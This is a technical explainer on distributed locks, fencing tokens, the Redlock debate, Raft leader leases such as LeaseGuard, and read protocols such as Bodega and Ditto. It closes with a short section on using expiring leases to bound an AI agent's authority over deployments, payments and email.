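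Later in the outage, leases did expire in EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual machines. Each physical server needed a current lease with a management system to accept new virtual machines. Maintaining these leases depended on DynamoDB, so they gradually expired over about two and a half hours. Running virtual machines kept working, but customers could not start new ones.

When DynamoDB recovered at 2:25 AM, so many servers needed new leases that the attempts timed out, and the retries added to the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the management system, and they didn't restore all the leases until 5:28. This was a failure of liveness, and AWS's account gives no sign that two managers ever controlled the same server at once.

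## How do fencing tokens stop late writes, and does every lock need them?

A late write does damage only if the protected resource accepts it. With a fencing token, the resource can recognize a request from an earlier holder and refuse it:

1. Each time the lock service grants the lease, it increases a counter and gives the new number to the holder.
2. The holder sends this number with every request to the resource.
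3. The resource keeps a record of the highest number it has accepted. It rejects any request with a lower number. Otherwise it carries out the request and updates its record in one atomic step, meaning that no other request can take effect partway through.

Kleppmann illustrates this with tokens 33 and 34. In the table, the previous holder had token 32.

| Event | Highest token on record at the storage server |
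|---|---|
| Client 1 gets the lease with token 33, then pauses. | 32 |
| The lease expires, and client 2 gets a new one with token 34. | 32 |
| Client 2 sends a write with token 34. The server accepts it. | 34 |
| Client 1 resumes and sends its write with token 33. The server rejects it. | 34 |

Client 1 does not have to detect that its lease has expired, and the server does not need a clock. Once the server has accepted token 34, it rejects token 33, even if the lock service's clock ran fast and the service granted 34 early. Clock errors can still cause the lock service to replace a working holder or to wait too long after a crash.

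Token numbers must never repeat or go backwards, even when a lock server crashes. Kleppmann points out that a counter on one server can be lost if that server fails, and separate counters on several servers can get out of sync. He concludes that issuing the tokens probably requires a consensus algorithm.

The storage server must check the token and perform the write as one atomic step, or the race from the stock example could occur inside the server. It might compare 33 with 32, pause, accept a write with token 34, and then carry out the write it had approved for 33. The server must also keep the highest token after a restart. If it stores copies of the data on several machines, a machine that takes over must have that token too.

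A request with the same number as the one on record must pass, since a holder usually sends many requests under one lease. Tokens therefore do not order a single holder's requests. If client 2 sends two writes and the network delays the first, the older write can still overwrite the newer one.

### A late write that passes the check

In Kleppmann's example, client 2 writes before client 1 resumes. If client 1's write arrives a little sooner, the server has not yet seen token 34 and accepts token 33, although the lease has expired. This can lose data. In the stock example, A has three sales to record and B has five, so the count should go from 20 to 12:

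| Event | Highest token on record | Count in the file |
|---|---|---|
| A gets token 33, reads 20, works out 17 and pauses. | 32 | 20 |
| A's lease expires. B gets token 34, reads 20 and works out 15. | 32 | 20 |
| A resumes and writes 17 with token 33. The server accepts it. | 33 | 17 |
| B writes 15 with token 34. The server accepts it. | 34 | 15 |

This time A's three sales are missing. The server applied the rule correctly to both writes, but B had worked out its new count before A changed the stored count.

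A's write would have been harmless if it had arrived before B read the file, because B would have read 17 and written 12. A token guarantees only that once the resource has recorded a number, no request with a lower number can take effect. This guarantee does not depend on when the lease expires.

It follows that B has to register its token before it reads. Let B read the file at time r and write it at time w, and let the server first record B's token at time t. If A's late write arrives at time x:

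- B's write erases A's update only if r < x < w.
- The server accepts A's write only if x < t.

In the table, the server first saw B's token when B wrote, so t = w and every late write between r and w got through. If B registers its token first, then t ≤ r, so x cannot be both earlier than t and later than r. B must also wait for the server to confirm the registration, because a registration still in transit does not stop late writes.

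With this rule, the server rejects A's 17 and accepts B's 15. A gets an error, so it takes the lease again, reads 15 and writes 12.

B can register its token in a separate request. It can also send the token with its read, if the server records tokens from reads as well as writes. Kleppmann first describes including a token with every write, which leaves this gap open, but he later advises enforcing tokens on all accesses made under the lock. In an example from the documentation for Hazelcast, which spreads data and locks across many machines, each new holder passes its token to the outside service after acquiring the lock. This is enough if the holder does so before reading.

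### Sequencers and lock-delay in Chubby

Google used this technique a decade before Kleppmann's post. Burrows describes protecting an existing file server when several programs compete to be the master that writes to it. The master acquires a Chubby lock and sends the lock's acquisition count with each write. The file server needs only one added "if" statement to reject a write whose count is lower than the current one. Google found this easier than making existing servers take part in a consensus protocol.

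In Chubby's sequencer, the lock's generation number serves as the token. The sequencer also records whether the client's lock is exclusive or shared, so a server can refuse a write from a client with only a shared lock.

A server can check a sequencer against the most recent one it has received, which is an ordinary fencing check and requires the new holder to register before it reads. The server can instead keep its own session with Chubby and check the sequencer against its cached information about the lock. Chubby changes this information only once no client can still be using an old copy, so the server should stop accepting the old sequencer before the new holder can begin, even if the new holder has not contacted the server yet. However, this method makes the server depend on its own connection to Chubby.

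For servers that cannot check sequencers, Chubby has the lock-delay of up to a minute described earlier. It applies only when a holder fails or becomes unreachable. If a holder releases its lock normally, another client can take it at once, so the delay does not protect against a request still in transit at that point. After a crash, the next client has to wait out the delay even if no late request exists.

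### Conditional writes

Some stores can reject an outdated write without any information about leases. In a conditional write, the client states which version of the data it expects to replace, and the store makes the change only if that version is still current. Chubby supports conditional writes to its own small files, using a number that increases whenever a file's contents change.

Object stores, cloud services that keep whole files under names, now have the same feature. Velobot Wiki's *Lease-Based Distributed Locks Without Illusions* lists the two conditions in Amazon's object store, S3. With If-Match, a client sends the version tag it received when it read the object, and S3 replaces the object only if the tag still matches. With If-None-Match, S3 creates an object only if none with that name exists.

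A conditional write can protect the stock count without a lock. Suppose A and B both read 20 from version 7 of the file. A writes 17 on condition that version 7 is still current, which creates version 8. B's write of 15 has the same condition, so the store rejects it. B then reads 17 from version 8, subtracts 5 to get 12, and tries again. If B writes first, A has to retry instead, and the count still ends at 12.

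But the store accepts whichever write comes first, even from an expired holder. That is fine for a stock count, because A's sales really happened, but not if the lease gives its holder authority over the contents. If B has taken over from A as the program that sets a price, the store could still accept A's late price if B had not yet changed the file.

A programmer can build fencing out of conditional writes by storing the token in the object:

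1. B reads version 7, which contains token 33.
2. B writes the same contents back with token 34, on condition that version 7 is current. This creates version 8.
3. If A now sends a write that it prepared from version 7, the store rejects it.
4. If A reads the object again, it finds token 34, which is higher than its own, and has to stop.

B's write in the second step registers B's token, so B can then work from version 8. The last step depends on A's program being correct, but not on how long A pauses. If another holder changes the object after A reads it, A's conditional write fails.

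### What a token cannot protect

Many resources cannot compare tokens. *Fencing Tokens* describes an older kind of fencing that can protect them. When the managers of a group of servers suspect that one has failed, they cut off its power, withdraw its access to the storage network, or instruct the disk to refuse its commands. This requires control over the suspected server's power or its access to storage, and the replacement server must wait until the cut-off has taken effect.

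Another option is to put a server in front of the resource to check the tokens. Every request then has to go through this server, and a request it has already forwarded can still arrive late. If neither approach is practical, Velobot Wiki recommends redesigning the system or claiming a weaker guarantee.

Detecting a lost lock afterwards is not the same as fencing. HackerNoon's *The Fencing Gap* describes a lock library for Amazon's DynamoDB database that detects a lost lock at its next heartbeat. By the time the library reports the error, the program may already have acted as though it still had exclusive access.

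Tokens also cannot make changes to several resources succeed or fail together. Suppose A's lease expires while A is moving $100 between accounts in two databases. A's withdrawal succeeds because it reaches the first database before B registers token 34 there. A's deposit fails because B has already registered token 34 with the second database, so $100 is missing.

If B registers with both databases before it reads either of them, A can't make any more changes after B starts. B still has to find the unfinished transfer and complete or reverse it, perhaps using a log in which A recorded the whole transfer before starting. Each database must also compare tokens only with others from the same lock, because comparing numbers from unrelated locks doesn't show who came first.

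Some effects happen outside the store. An email service might accept a request with token 33 while A's lease is valid, queue the message, and send it after B has registered token 34. The service could check the token again just before sending, but it can't recall an email it has already sent.

### Locks for efficiency and locks for correctness

Not every lock needs fencing tokens. Kleppmann asks what would happen if the lock failed. If a lock used for efficiency fails, two machines do the same work, and the company might pay Amazon an extra five cents or a user might get the same notification twice. If a lock used for correctness fails, the result could be a corrupted file, lost data or the wrong dose of a drug.

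A lock used only for efficiency does not need a fencing token, because an occasional failure is less trouble than preventing it. A lock used for correctness needs a token, or a conditional write if that is enough for the task. The type of lock depends on the work it protects, not on the software, since the same software could guard against duplicate reminders, which are a nuisance, or duplicate payment orders, which may be serious errors.

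Kleppmann made this distinction while criticizing Redlock, a lock algorithm for the Redis database. He argued that Redlock was too elaborate for locks used only for efficiency and not safe enough for locks needed for correctness.

### How Redlock works

Programmers often use Redis for locks because it is fast and can delete a key automatically after a set time. To take a lock, a client creates a key if it does not already exist, giving it a long random value and an expiry time of perhaps 30 seconds. To release the lock, the client deletes the key only if the value is still the same. Without that check, a client whose lock had expired could delete the next client's lock.

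A single Redis server can fail, so operators often keep a replica ready to take over. Redis does not wait for the replica before it confirms a write. If the main server confirms a lock and crashes before copying it to the replica, the replica can give the same lock to another client.

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis, designed Redlock to avoid this. Valkey, an open-source database that grew out of Redis, has a description of the algorithm in its documentation. It normally uses five servers that do not copy data to one another:

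1. The client notes the time, T1.
2. It tries to create the same key, with the same random value, on all five servers. It gives each server only a short time to answer, for example 5 to 50 milliseconds for a ten-second lock, so that a dead server does not hold it up.
3. It notes the time again, T2. It has the lock only if at least three servers created the key and T2 − T1 is less than the lock's term.
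4. It may use the lock for the term minus (T2 − T1), minus an allowance for clock drift.
5. If it did not get the lock, it deletes its key from all five servers and tries again after a random delay.

For example, if a client takes 0.2 seconds to acquire a ten-second lock and allows 0.1 seconds for clock drift, it can use the lock for 9.7 seconds. No server can have created the key before T1, so none of the keys should expire until ten seconds after T1. While three servers still have the key, no other client can acquire it on three of the five servers.

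A crashed server might forget a lock when it restarts. To prevent this, the operator can have each server save every write to disk before answering. A restarted server can instead stay out of use for slightly longer than the longest lock term, much like a restarted acceptor in PaxosLease.

Redlock's random value shows which client created a key, but it does not increase with each grant, so it cannot serve as a fencing token. Kleppmann considered this reason enough to avoid Redlock where correctness depends on the lock.

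### Kleppmann's examples of two holders

Kleppmann also argued that bad timing could make Redlock give the lock to two clients at once. One of his examples involves a clock that jumps:

1. Client 1 gets the lock from servers A, B and C. It cannot reach D and E.
2. The clock on C jumps forward, so C deletes the key too early.
3. Client 2 gets the lock from C, D and E. It cannot reach A and B.

Client 1 now has keys only on A and B, but it is not notified of the deletion, so both clients act as though they hold the lock. The clock jump caused the deletion because Redis timed its keys by the time-of-day clock instead of a monotonic one.

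In his other example, the clocks are accurate but client 1 pauses:

1. Client 1 requests the lock from all five servers, which grant it.
2. Client 1 pauses before it can read their replies.
3. The keys expire on all five servers, and client 2 gets the lock.
4. Client 1 resumes, reads the old replies and acts as though it has the lock.

Kleppmann argued that Redlock depends on clocks for safety, while consensus algorithms such as Paxos need them only for liveness. He recommended a single Redis server for locks used only for efficiency, and a consensus system such as ZooKeeper, with fencing tokens on every access, when correctness depends on the lock.

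### Sanfilippo's reply

Sanfilippo had invited analysis of Redlock in its original description and had reviewed a draft of Kleppmann's post. He replied to the post the next day under his online name, antirez (2016), and disagreed with most of it.

On the clock example, he argued that Redlock needs clocks to run at roughly the same speed but not to show the same time. Redlock would still work, he said, if one machine counted five seconds as 4.5 and another as 5.5. He added that administrators can avoid changing the time and that synchronization software can correct a clock gradually. But he agreed that Redis and Redlock should use monotonic clocks, and said he would make the change in Redis within weeks.

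Kleppmann's example was therefore a valid objection to Redis as it then worked, but a monotonic clock would remove it without any change to the algorithm. Redlock would still need to allow enough time for drift. If clocks could be wrong by 10%, a client would have to stop using a ten-second lock after about 8.2 seconds. Computer clocks are normally far more accurate, so sudden changes are the more realistic danger. Julia Evans wrote in *TIL clock skew exists* (2016) that people she knew had experienced clock problems.

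Sanfilippo was right about the pause example. A Redlock client reads the clock before it requests the lock (T1) and again after it receives the replies (T2). If it paused in between until the keys expired, T2 − T1 is longer than the lock's term and the client discards the lock. The same check covers slow networks, so a delay during acquisition can make the attempt fail but cannot produce a second holder. However, the check needs a clock that keeps counting during the pause, and some monotonic clocks stop while a machine is suspended.

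A client can still pause after the second check. Sanfilippo acknowledged this and pointed out that every lock with an expiry time has the same problem. The problem is a reason to use fencing, but it is a reason to prefer ZooKeeper's locks to Redlock only if the programmer also uses ZooKeeper's numbers as tokens.

### Can a random value replace a rising number?

Sanfilippo argued that Redlock's random value could provide the same protection as a fencing token. The client writes the random value into the shared resource, reads the data, works out the change, and writes the result only if the random value is still there.

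This prevents the lost update in the stock example. Once B has written its value into the resource, A's late write fails because A's value is no longer there. B writes its value before it reads the count, so A's write also can't take effect between B's read and B's write, as it could if a holder sent its fencing token only with its writes.

Random values do not always keep out an expired holder, because they do not reveal which client got the lock later. Suppose client A acquires the lock and pauses before writing its value into the resource. Client B then acquires the lock, writes its own value and completes one of two related changes. A resumes and replaces B's value with its own. B's second change fails, and A finds the data half changed. With rising numbers, the resource would have rejected A's 33 because it had already recorded B's 34.

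Sanfilippo did not think the order in which clients acquired the lock would often matter, and noted that pauses may cause them to reach the resource in a different order. That is true, but a fencing check does not require them to arrive in order. The resource accepts a write with token 33 if it arrives before one with token 34, and rejects it if it arrives after.

He also proposed a way to add rising numbers to Redlock. He argued that a store that can reject every outdated token must be linearizable, so it could also issue a new number to each client that acquires a Redlock. The client would have to check the time again after receiving its number. Otherwise A could acquire the lock and pause until it expired, B could acquire it and take number 33, and A could then resume and take 34. With the check, A would discover that its lock had expired and would not use 34.

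With that check, the proposal answers Kleppmann's objection that Redlock has no fencing tokens. But the store now provides the dependable counter that Redlock lacks, and it could probably manage the lock itself. The five Redis servers then mainly reduce the number of clients competing for the lock.

### Why lock a store that can reject conflicts?

Sanfilippo's broadest objection was that people need distributed locks most when they have no other control over the resource, as when they call another company's service or use a lock to control the movement of physical objects. He questioned why anyone would need a lock with strong guarantees if the resource can already resolve conflicts, since a weak lock that usually kept clients from duplicating work would be enough.

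He was right that many programs could use conditional writes instead of a lock. But a resource has to do much less to check a fencing token than to sort out conflicts. Burrows's file server compares two numbers and needs no information about which changes belong together. The lock is still needed to select one client to carry out a long series of changes, and the token prevents an earlier client from interfering once the new one has registered.

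Sanfilippo was also right that fencing is often impossible, but this does not make Redlock safe in those cases. If a resource accepts every request and a request can arrive late, no lock service can guarantee that only one client affects the resource at a time. The programmer can make such overlap less likely, or design the work so that doing it twice does no harm.

Kleppmann's general preference for consensus systems also needs some qualification. ZooKeeper and etcd use timers to expire sessions and leases, so a client can lose its lock too early because of a clock error and may keep working. But the system still records one current holder and gives each new holder a higher number than the last. If a clock jump gives Redlock two holders, the resource can't use their random values to determine which one got the lock later. This ordering seems the strongest reason to prefer a consensus system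 for correctness, but it helps only if the resource checks the numbers.

Kleppmann added a note acknowledging that Sanfilippo had made good points, but he stood by his conclusions. Their exchange led other programmers to examine their own locks. On 20 February 2016, in *Do we need lock fencing?*, Harlow (2016) asked fellow developers of the cloud software OpenStack whether their project needed a way to fence changes as it moved to more distributed locks.

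### Current advice on Redlock

The Redis documentation that Valkey adapted now includes much of Kleppmann's advice in a disclaimer. The disclaimer recommends implementing fencing tokens with any distributed lock, especially if the work may take a long time, and cautions against assuming that a process keeps its lock for as long as it is running.

According to the same disclaimer, Valkey does not use a monotonic clock to expire keys, so a change to the system's wall clock could let more than one process hold the same lock. Sanfilippo agreed to fix this problem in Redis in 2016. Valkey marks the whole page as under review and likely to contain errors, so the page is not a reliable source on how current versions measure time.

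Sanfilippo's website now has a guide, antirez's *The Redlock Algorithm*, that recommends fencing tokens for critical applications and notes that Redlock's random values have no order. For absolute correctness, it suggests a consensus system such as etcd or ZooKeeper. The guide is part of antirez's *Redis Patterns and Documentation for AI Coding Agents*, a collection that refers readers to Redis's official documentation for authoritative information.

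The guide also lists access to outside resources without built-in concurrency control as an appropriate use of Redlock. Such a resource usually cannot reject a late request, so this advice is safe only if occasional overlap is acceptable. A companion page, antirez's *Distributed Locking with Redis*, suggests as one option accepting rare lock violations and making the work idempotent, so that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once.

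Redisson, a library that connects Java programs to Redis and Valkey, used to include an implementation of Redlock. According to Redisson's *What Is the Redlock Algorithm?*, the library now discourages its use in favor of an ordinary lock and a lock that issues fencing tokens. Redisson's *Locks and synchronizers* recommends the fenced lock for protecting an outside resource from an expired holder, but describes all the library's locks as advisory. The fenced lock issues a higher number with each grant, but developers still have to make the resource check it.

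## When can a database leader rely on its lease alone?

In a replicated database, the other servers check a leader's writes much as a resource checks fencing tokens. Each election begins a new epoch, and a write takes effect only once a majority of servers have stored it. If the other servers lose contact with a leader and elect a replacement, the old leader can't complete another write, because every majority includes at least one server that voted for the replacement and now rejects messages from the old epoch.

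A read can avoid this check. The old leader still has a copy of the data in memory, and if it answers from that copy, no other server sees the request. If the new leader has since changed the data, the answer is out of date, and the client can't tell from the reply.

A leader lease, such as the one Chubby's master holds, prevents this because no other leader can complete a write during the term. Nothing else checks the answer, so the guarantee depends entirely on the lease and the clocks that time it. *LeaseGuard* (Davis, Demirbas and Deng, 2025) cites a recent theorem by Katsarakis and others showing that some assumption about timing is unavoidable. In the asynchronous model, a system that tolerates even one crash cannot guarantee linearizable reads if a server answers them without contacting any other server.

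### How Raft checks each read

Raft is the consensus protocol behind etcd and several large databases, including MongoDB, CockroachDB and TiDB. The leader adds each write to a log, a numbered list of changes, and sends the new entry to the other servers, called followers. Once a majority have stored the entry, it is committed, and the leader applies the change and confirms it to the client. Followers learn of the commit slightly later, from the leader's next message.

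If followers receive no messages from the leader within the election timeout, one of them starts a new epoch (Raft calls it a "term") and requests votes. A server does not vote for any candidate whose log is behind its own. Every committed entry is on a majority of servers, and a candidate needs votes from a majority, so a new leader always has every committed entry, a property called Leader Completeness.

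To avoid returning outdated data, a standard Raft leader confirms that it is still the leader by exchanging messages with a majority before answering each read. A programmer in the forum discussion *Is this type of read really linearizable?* asks whether the leader could lose contact just after this exchange and then return old data. It could, but the read would still be linearizable because the client had already sent its request when the majority replied. The read can therefore count as having happened at that moment, before any write by a new leader.

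The check adds a network round trip to every read, and its messages compete with those that replicate writes. MongoDB's version of Raft uses a different check with similar overhead. When a user requests a consistent read, the leader adds an empty entry to the log and waits for a majority to store it.

Elections are rare in any one group of servers, but a large operator can't ignore them. Davis and colleagues at MongoDB report that the company's public cloud service has about 200,000 Raft groups. Half of these groups have an election each week, and half of those elections are unplanned. The database therefore does an extra check on every read to prevent errors that could occur only around an election.

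### Earlier leases and their faults

Diego Ongaro, one of Raft's inventors, proposed a leader lease in his 2014 thesis. As *Can We Rely On Timers For Distributed Algorithms?* explains, the leader starts a timer and sends a message to every follower. Followers that reply will not vote for anyone else until an election timeout has passed. Once a majority have replied, the leader can answer reads from memory until its timer reaches the election timeout, less an allowance for clock drift. The developers of TiKV, the storage layer of TiDB, compared log entries, majority checks and leases as ways to prevent stale reads, and adopted leases.

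However, leases slow recovery. Under Ongaro's scheme, the followers can't replace a crashed leader until they are free to vote again. YugabyteDB lets them elect a new leader sooner, but according to Yugabyte's *Low Latency Reads in Geo-Distributed SQL with Raft Leader Leases*, that leader can't serve reads until it has its own lease. Davis and colleagues cite a ten-second outage after an election in TiDB. Requests that pile up during such a wait may overwhelm the new leader.

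Ongaro described the lease in a few sentences and did not implement it. Davis and colleagues blame this lack of detail for faults in two widely used Raft libraries:

- HashiCorp's library can return outdated data if messages arrive late, or if a new leader has no record of the previous leader's lease. Users reported these faults in 2016.
- etcd's library can do so because it miscalculates when a lease ends. A user reported this in 2024.

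The second fault affects programs that choose the library's lease-based reads instead of its majority checks. Several years earlier, ericz (2017) had asked in *Trying to understand raft leader lease in etcd's implementation* why a leader using this option did not check whether its lease had expired before answering. The etcd database itself does not use leases for its default reads, as Hu and colleagues note when explaining why those reads were slow in their tests.

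All these faults were still open when Davis and colleagues wrote in December 2025, and it is unclear whether either project has fixed them since. etcd released a new version of its Raft library with etcd 3.7.0 in July 2026, but the main changes in the announcement do not concern lease reads. Anyone using leases from either library should check whether their version still has these faults.

### The log as the lease

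LeaseGuard, the protocol that Davis and colleagues designed, needs no separate lease messages. The newest committed entry in the leader's log serves as its lease. All servers use the same lease length, Δ.

1. **Writing.** The leader records the current time in each new log entry before sending it to the followers.
2. **Reading.** The leader may answer reads from memory while its newest committed entry is less than Δ old. Each new committed write therefore renews the lease.
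3. **Taking over.** The followers can elect a new leader at any time, even during the old leader's lease. By Leader Completeness, the new leader's log contains the entry that serves as that lease.
4. **Waiting to commit.** The new leader does not commit anything until every entry from earlier epochs in its log is more than Δ old. In the meantime it accepts writes and copies them to followers, but does not confirm them to clients.
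5. **Reading during the wait.** The new leader can use the old leader's lease to answer reads too, unless the answer depends on an entry that the old leader may or may not have committed.

If no writes arrive, the leader can renew its lease by committing an empty entry. Before a planned shutdown, it can commit a final entry that ends the lease, so its successor doesn't have to wait.

The example below has three servers, A, B and C, and a ten-second lease. A is the leader, and all the clocks are accurate. The database records a shop's stock of 50 apples, 20 pears and 5 plums.

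| Seconds | Server A | Server B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Adds entry 5, which changes apples to 80. B's reply makes a majority, so A commits the entry and confirms it to the client. | Stores entry 5. |
| 0.1 | Adds entry 6, which changes pears to 17, and sends it to B. A partition then cuts A off from B and C. | Stores entry 6, but the reply does not reach A. B has not yet heard that entry 5 is committed. |
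| 3 | Still acts as leader and answers reads: 80 apples, 20 pears, 5 plums. | Becomes leader with C's vote. Answers 5 plums, but refuses reads of apples or pears. |
| 4 | Still answers 5 plums. | Accepts a write that changes plums to 9 and copies it to C as entry 7. Does not commit it, and still answers 5 plums. |
| 10 | Entry 5 is now ten seconds old, so A stops answering reads. | Still waiting for entry 6 to reach the same age. |
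| Just after 10.1 | Refuses all reads. | Commits entries 5, 6 and 7 and confirms the change to plums. Answers 80 apples, 17 pears and 9 plums. |

Between 3 and 10 seconds there are two leaders, and both answer reads. This is safe because neither can commit a write, since A can't reach a majority and B is waiting. Any write a client sends to A during this time will fail, and A will step down when it regains contact and finds the newer epoch.

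B has to refuse reads of apples and pears because it can't determine whether A committed entries 5 and 6. If B ignored both entries, it would answer 50 apples, although A has already confirmed the change to 80. If B applied both, it would answer 17 pears while A was still answering 20, and a client that asked B and then A would see the stock go back up. Davis and colleagues call these entries the limbo region. No entry in it affects plums, so B can answer reads of plums.

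A pause at A between checking its lease and answering would not make the read incorrect, for the same reason as in vKV.

Davis and colleagues wrote a formal model of the protocol, but their first version treated several steps as one, which hid the fault that the refusal rule fixes. In *LeaseGuard: Raft Leader Leases Done Right*, a joint blog post by Davis and Demirbas, Davis credits Deng, one of the designers, with seeing that the rule was necessary. The paper also gives a written proof that reads are linearizable.

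### How much faster is it?

Davis and colleagues added LeaseGuard to LogCabin, a small database that serves as Raft's reference implementation. They ran it on three Amazon servers, with a round-trip time of about 155 microseconds between servers and clocks accurate to within 50 microseconds.

Leases cut the network round trips between servers for a consistent read from one to zero. Write throughput rose from about 1,000 to about 10,000 per second because reads no longer competed with writes. In the failover test, the client sent 30,000 requests per second, a third of them writes, so LeaseGuard completed essentially all the writes.

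The tenfold gain may not carry over to other databases. Majority checks slowed LogCabin far more than they slowed a simulation of the same protocols, where they slowed writes by only 6% even with a ten-millisecond delay between servers. Ongaro's lease, which Davis and colleagues implemented for comparison, also made reads just as fast as LeaseGuard did.

LeaseGuard's main advantage appears after a leader fails. In one test, the leader crashed at 500 milliseconds, the followers elected a replacement at 1,000, and the old lease ended at 1,500. Without the rules for reading and accepting writes early, the new leader was unavailable for the last half-second. With them, it answered 9,930 of the 10,000 reads attempted in that time. The other 70 each depended on one of 37 entries in the limbo region. When the lease ended, the new leader confirmed its waiting writes almost at once, briefly reaching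 90 per millisecond.

The 99% figure depends on how clients spread their requests across keys. The test used 1,000 keys, and the most popular received only 1.6% of requests. If most requests concern a few keys, the uncertain entries are more likely to affect those keys. Davis and colleagues simulated this with 100 uncertain entries and found that the new leader could answer fewer reads as requests became more concentrated. In the most extreme case, one key received 61% of requests.

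The paper's experiments also used a lease twice as long as the election timeout, to create a gap for testing the new rules. For a fixed timeout, the paper recommends making the two equal. The old lease has then usually expired by the time a new leader replaces a crashed one, so the early reads matter mainly when an election happens sooner, for example because an operator or a faster failure detector starts it.

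### Which part needs better clocks

Most of LeaseGuard works with ordinary timers, as long as their drift has a known bound. The leader starts a timer when it creates an entry, and each follower starts one when it receives the entry. The leader's timer therefore starts first and, with a margin for drift, also ends first, as the containment rule for leases requires.

Only the rule that lets a new leader read under the old lease needs more than this. The following example shows why timers are not enough, again with a ten-second lease:

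1. A is the leader. Its last entry reaches C immediately, but takes four seconds to reach B.
2. B becomes leader with C's vote, and then loses contact with the others before committing anything.
3. C becomes leader with A's vote. B receives no news of this and also continues to act as leader.
4. Ten seconds after A created the entry, C's timer ends, and C begins to commit writes.
5. B's timer has four seconds left. Until it ends, B continues to answer reads under A's lease, without C's new writes.

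If the entry records when A created it, B and C both measure its age from the same moment. But they have to compare a time from A's clock with their own clocks, so the clocks must agree closely and there must be a reliable limit on how far wrong each one can be.

A clock with bounded uncertainty returns a range that is certain to contain the true time, such as 12:00:00 plus or minus 50 microseconds. Suppose an entry's recorded range is t₁ and the current range is t₂. A new leader can be sure that the entry is more than Δ old only if

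t₁.latest + Δ < t₂.earliest

With a ten-second lease and an error of 50 microseconds on each clock, the new leader waits about 10.0001 seconds by its own clock. The old leader has to stop slightly early to allow for the error.

Such clocks used to be hard to obtain. Google's Spanner database used them in 2012, with an average error of 4 milliseconds, but relied on GPS receivers and atomic clocks in Google's own data centers. Amazon has offered its customers clocks with microsecond precision since 2023, along with software that calculates the limits of their error.

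If the true time falls outside the stated range, a new leader may begin committing while an old one is still answering reads. In the failover example, if a clock error makes B commit the change to 9 plums at seven seconds, A will keep answering 5 plums for three more seconds. The timer-based version can fail the same way if a clock drifts faster than its assumed limit.

A's writes still fail, because they need a majority. But a client can use A's outdated answer in a new write. If it reads 5 plums from A, subtracts one sale, and sends the result to B, B will accept the 4 as a write in the current epoch and overwrite the 9. The epoch check can't prevent this, because the write comes through the current leader. If the write were conditional on the version the client read, B would reject it, because that version is no longer current.

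### A leader that renews its lease but cannot work

In most earlier designs, a leader renews its lease with a message separate from its other work. A leader with a full or broken disk may be unable to write to its log but still able to send these messages. The followers then keep renewing its lease instead of electing a replacement, so the database can't accept writes even though most of its servers are healthy. Davis and colleagues call this a "faux leader".

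In LeaseGuard, a leader can renew its lease only by committing a log entry, so the lease expires if the leader cannot commit one. The entry can be empty, however, so a current lease shows that the leader can still replicate entries but not that it can carry out every request. For instance, a fault in the code that handles reads might not affect renewal.

A fault report for etcd shows that a leader may also fail to detect its own condition. In *disk write failed and network partitioned leader was not able to step*, chaochn47 describes a production cluster of three servers that had two leaders at once. The old leader's storage had failed and it had lost contact with the other servers. Under etcd's design it should have stepped down, but it did not. The other servers had replaced it, so it was not blocking the cluster, but it was dangerous because it might still answer reads.

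### Local reads on other servers

A leader lease does little to speed up reads for a client on another continent, since every read still has to travel to the leader. Bodega, a protocol by Hu and colleagues, lets other servers answer reads too. A shared record called the roster names the leader and, for each key, the servers that may answer reads from memory. Servers grant one another leases on the roster, and a listed server needs leases from a majority before it can answer. Every write to a key must reach all the servers listed for it. If one of them receives a read while a write to the same key is under way, it normally holds the read until the write is committed. On clusters of five servers in different places, with workloads that included some writes, average reads were 5.6 to 13.1 times as fast as under earlier protocols. However, a crash of any listed server can block writes. When Hu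 and colleagues crashed one, the others took about 1.1 seconds to detect it and then waited 2.6 seconds for its lease to expire. Writes stopped immediately, but reads at the remaining servers continued until the change of roster began. A planned change to the roster took about 75 milliseconds.

Panas (2026), in *Ditto*, argues that no fixed choice of servers suits all conditions, because every group that can answer a read must share a member with every group that can complete a write. If any server can answer reads alone, each write must reach all of them, and one slow server delays every write. If a read must consult two servers, writes can bypass a slow one, but reads take longer. Ditto switches between such arrangements while the database runs. It keeps the current arrangement in a second replicated record, which every server can read locally under a lease, so it still depends on bounded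 clock drift. Panas tested it on an emulated network of five Amazon regions, in which one server became 600 milliseconds slower partway through. Ditto began with local reads that took no measurable time, then switched to groups of two, after which reads and writes each took 222 milliseconds in the worst case. A database that kept using local reads had slightly faster reads, at 188 milliseconds, but its writes took 640. Panas programmed the switch to happen at the right moment and left deciding when to switch for later work. The tests did not include Bodega, which falls outside Panas's model because it tracks conflicts between reads and writes separately for each key.

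## Which lease guarantees carry over to an AI agent's authority?

The leaseholders described so far run fixed programs. An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and calls tools, such as a command that installs software or a service that sends email. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose authority it uses. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), observes that agents choose their own course of action while permissions and circumstances may change. An agent can also crash, hang or lose contact like any other program, so a principal has the same reason as a file server to grant authority that expires.

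### Who grants, holds and renews the lease?

The grantor is the system that records the principal's approval and refuses conflicting requests. The holder is one run of the agent, which consists of the language model and the software that runs it. That software can renew the lease automatically, as etcd's client library does, so renewal need not involve the model. The protected resource is the service that carries out the agent's action.

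| What the agent does | Grantor | Protected resource | What the resource has to check besides the lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploys software | The system that records release approvals | The deployment service | Which version the approval covers |
| Spends money | The system that sets budgets | The payment service | How much of the budget is left |
| Sends messages | The system that controls the sender's account | The email service | Which recipients and contents the principal allowed |

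*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) distinguishes authentication, which identifies the caller, from an authority lease, which specifies what the caller may do in the current task. In that design, the lease ends early if the task changes or somebody withdraws an approval. One job may also need several permissions, because permission to read a record doesn't include permission to send it. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that reads records, shares a draft with a reviewer and sends the finished report to someone outside the organisation.

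An expiry time alone can't enforce a budget, because the amount left depends on what has already been spent. Suppose two copies of an agent carry the same signed token, which allows $500 of purchases. If the payment service checks only the signature and expiry time, each copy can spend $500. In *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, Schrock (2026) gives this as one reason a signed token alone is not enough. The payment service also needs a shared record of what the copies have spent.

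### Can the agent enforce its own lease?

A database leader stops answering reads when its own timer runs out. An agent could stop similarly if the software around the model blocked its calls, or if the model followed an instruction to stop. Both checks happen on the holder's side, where a pause or a late message can defeat them. An instruction also fails if the model doesn't learn that its authority has ended.

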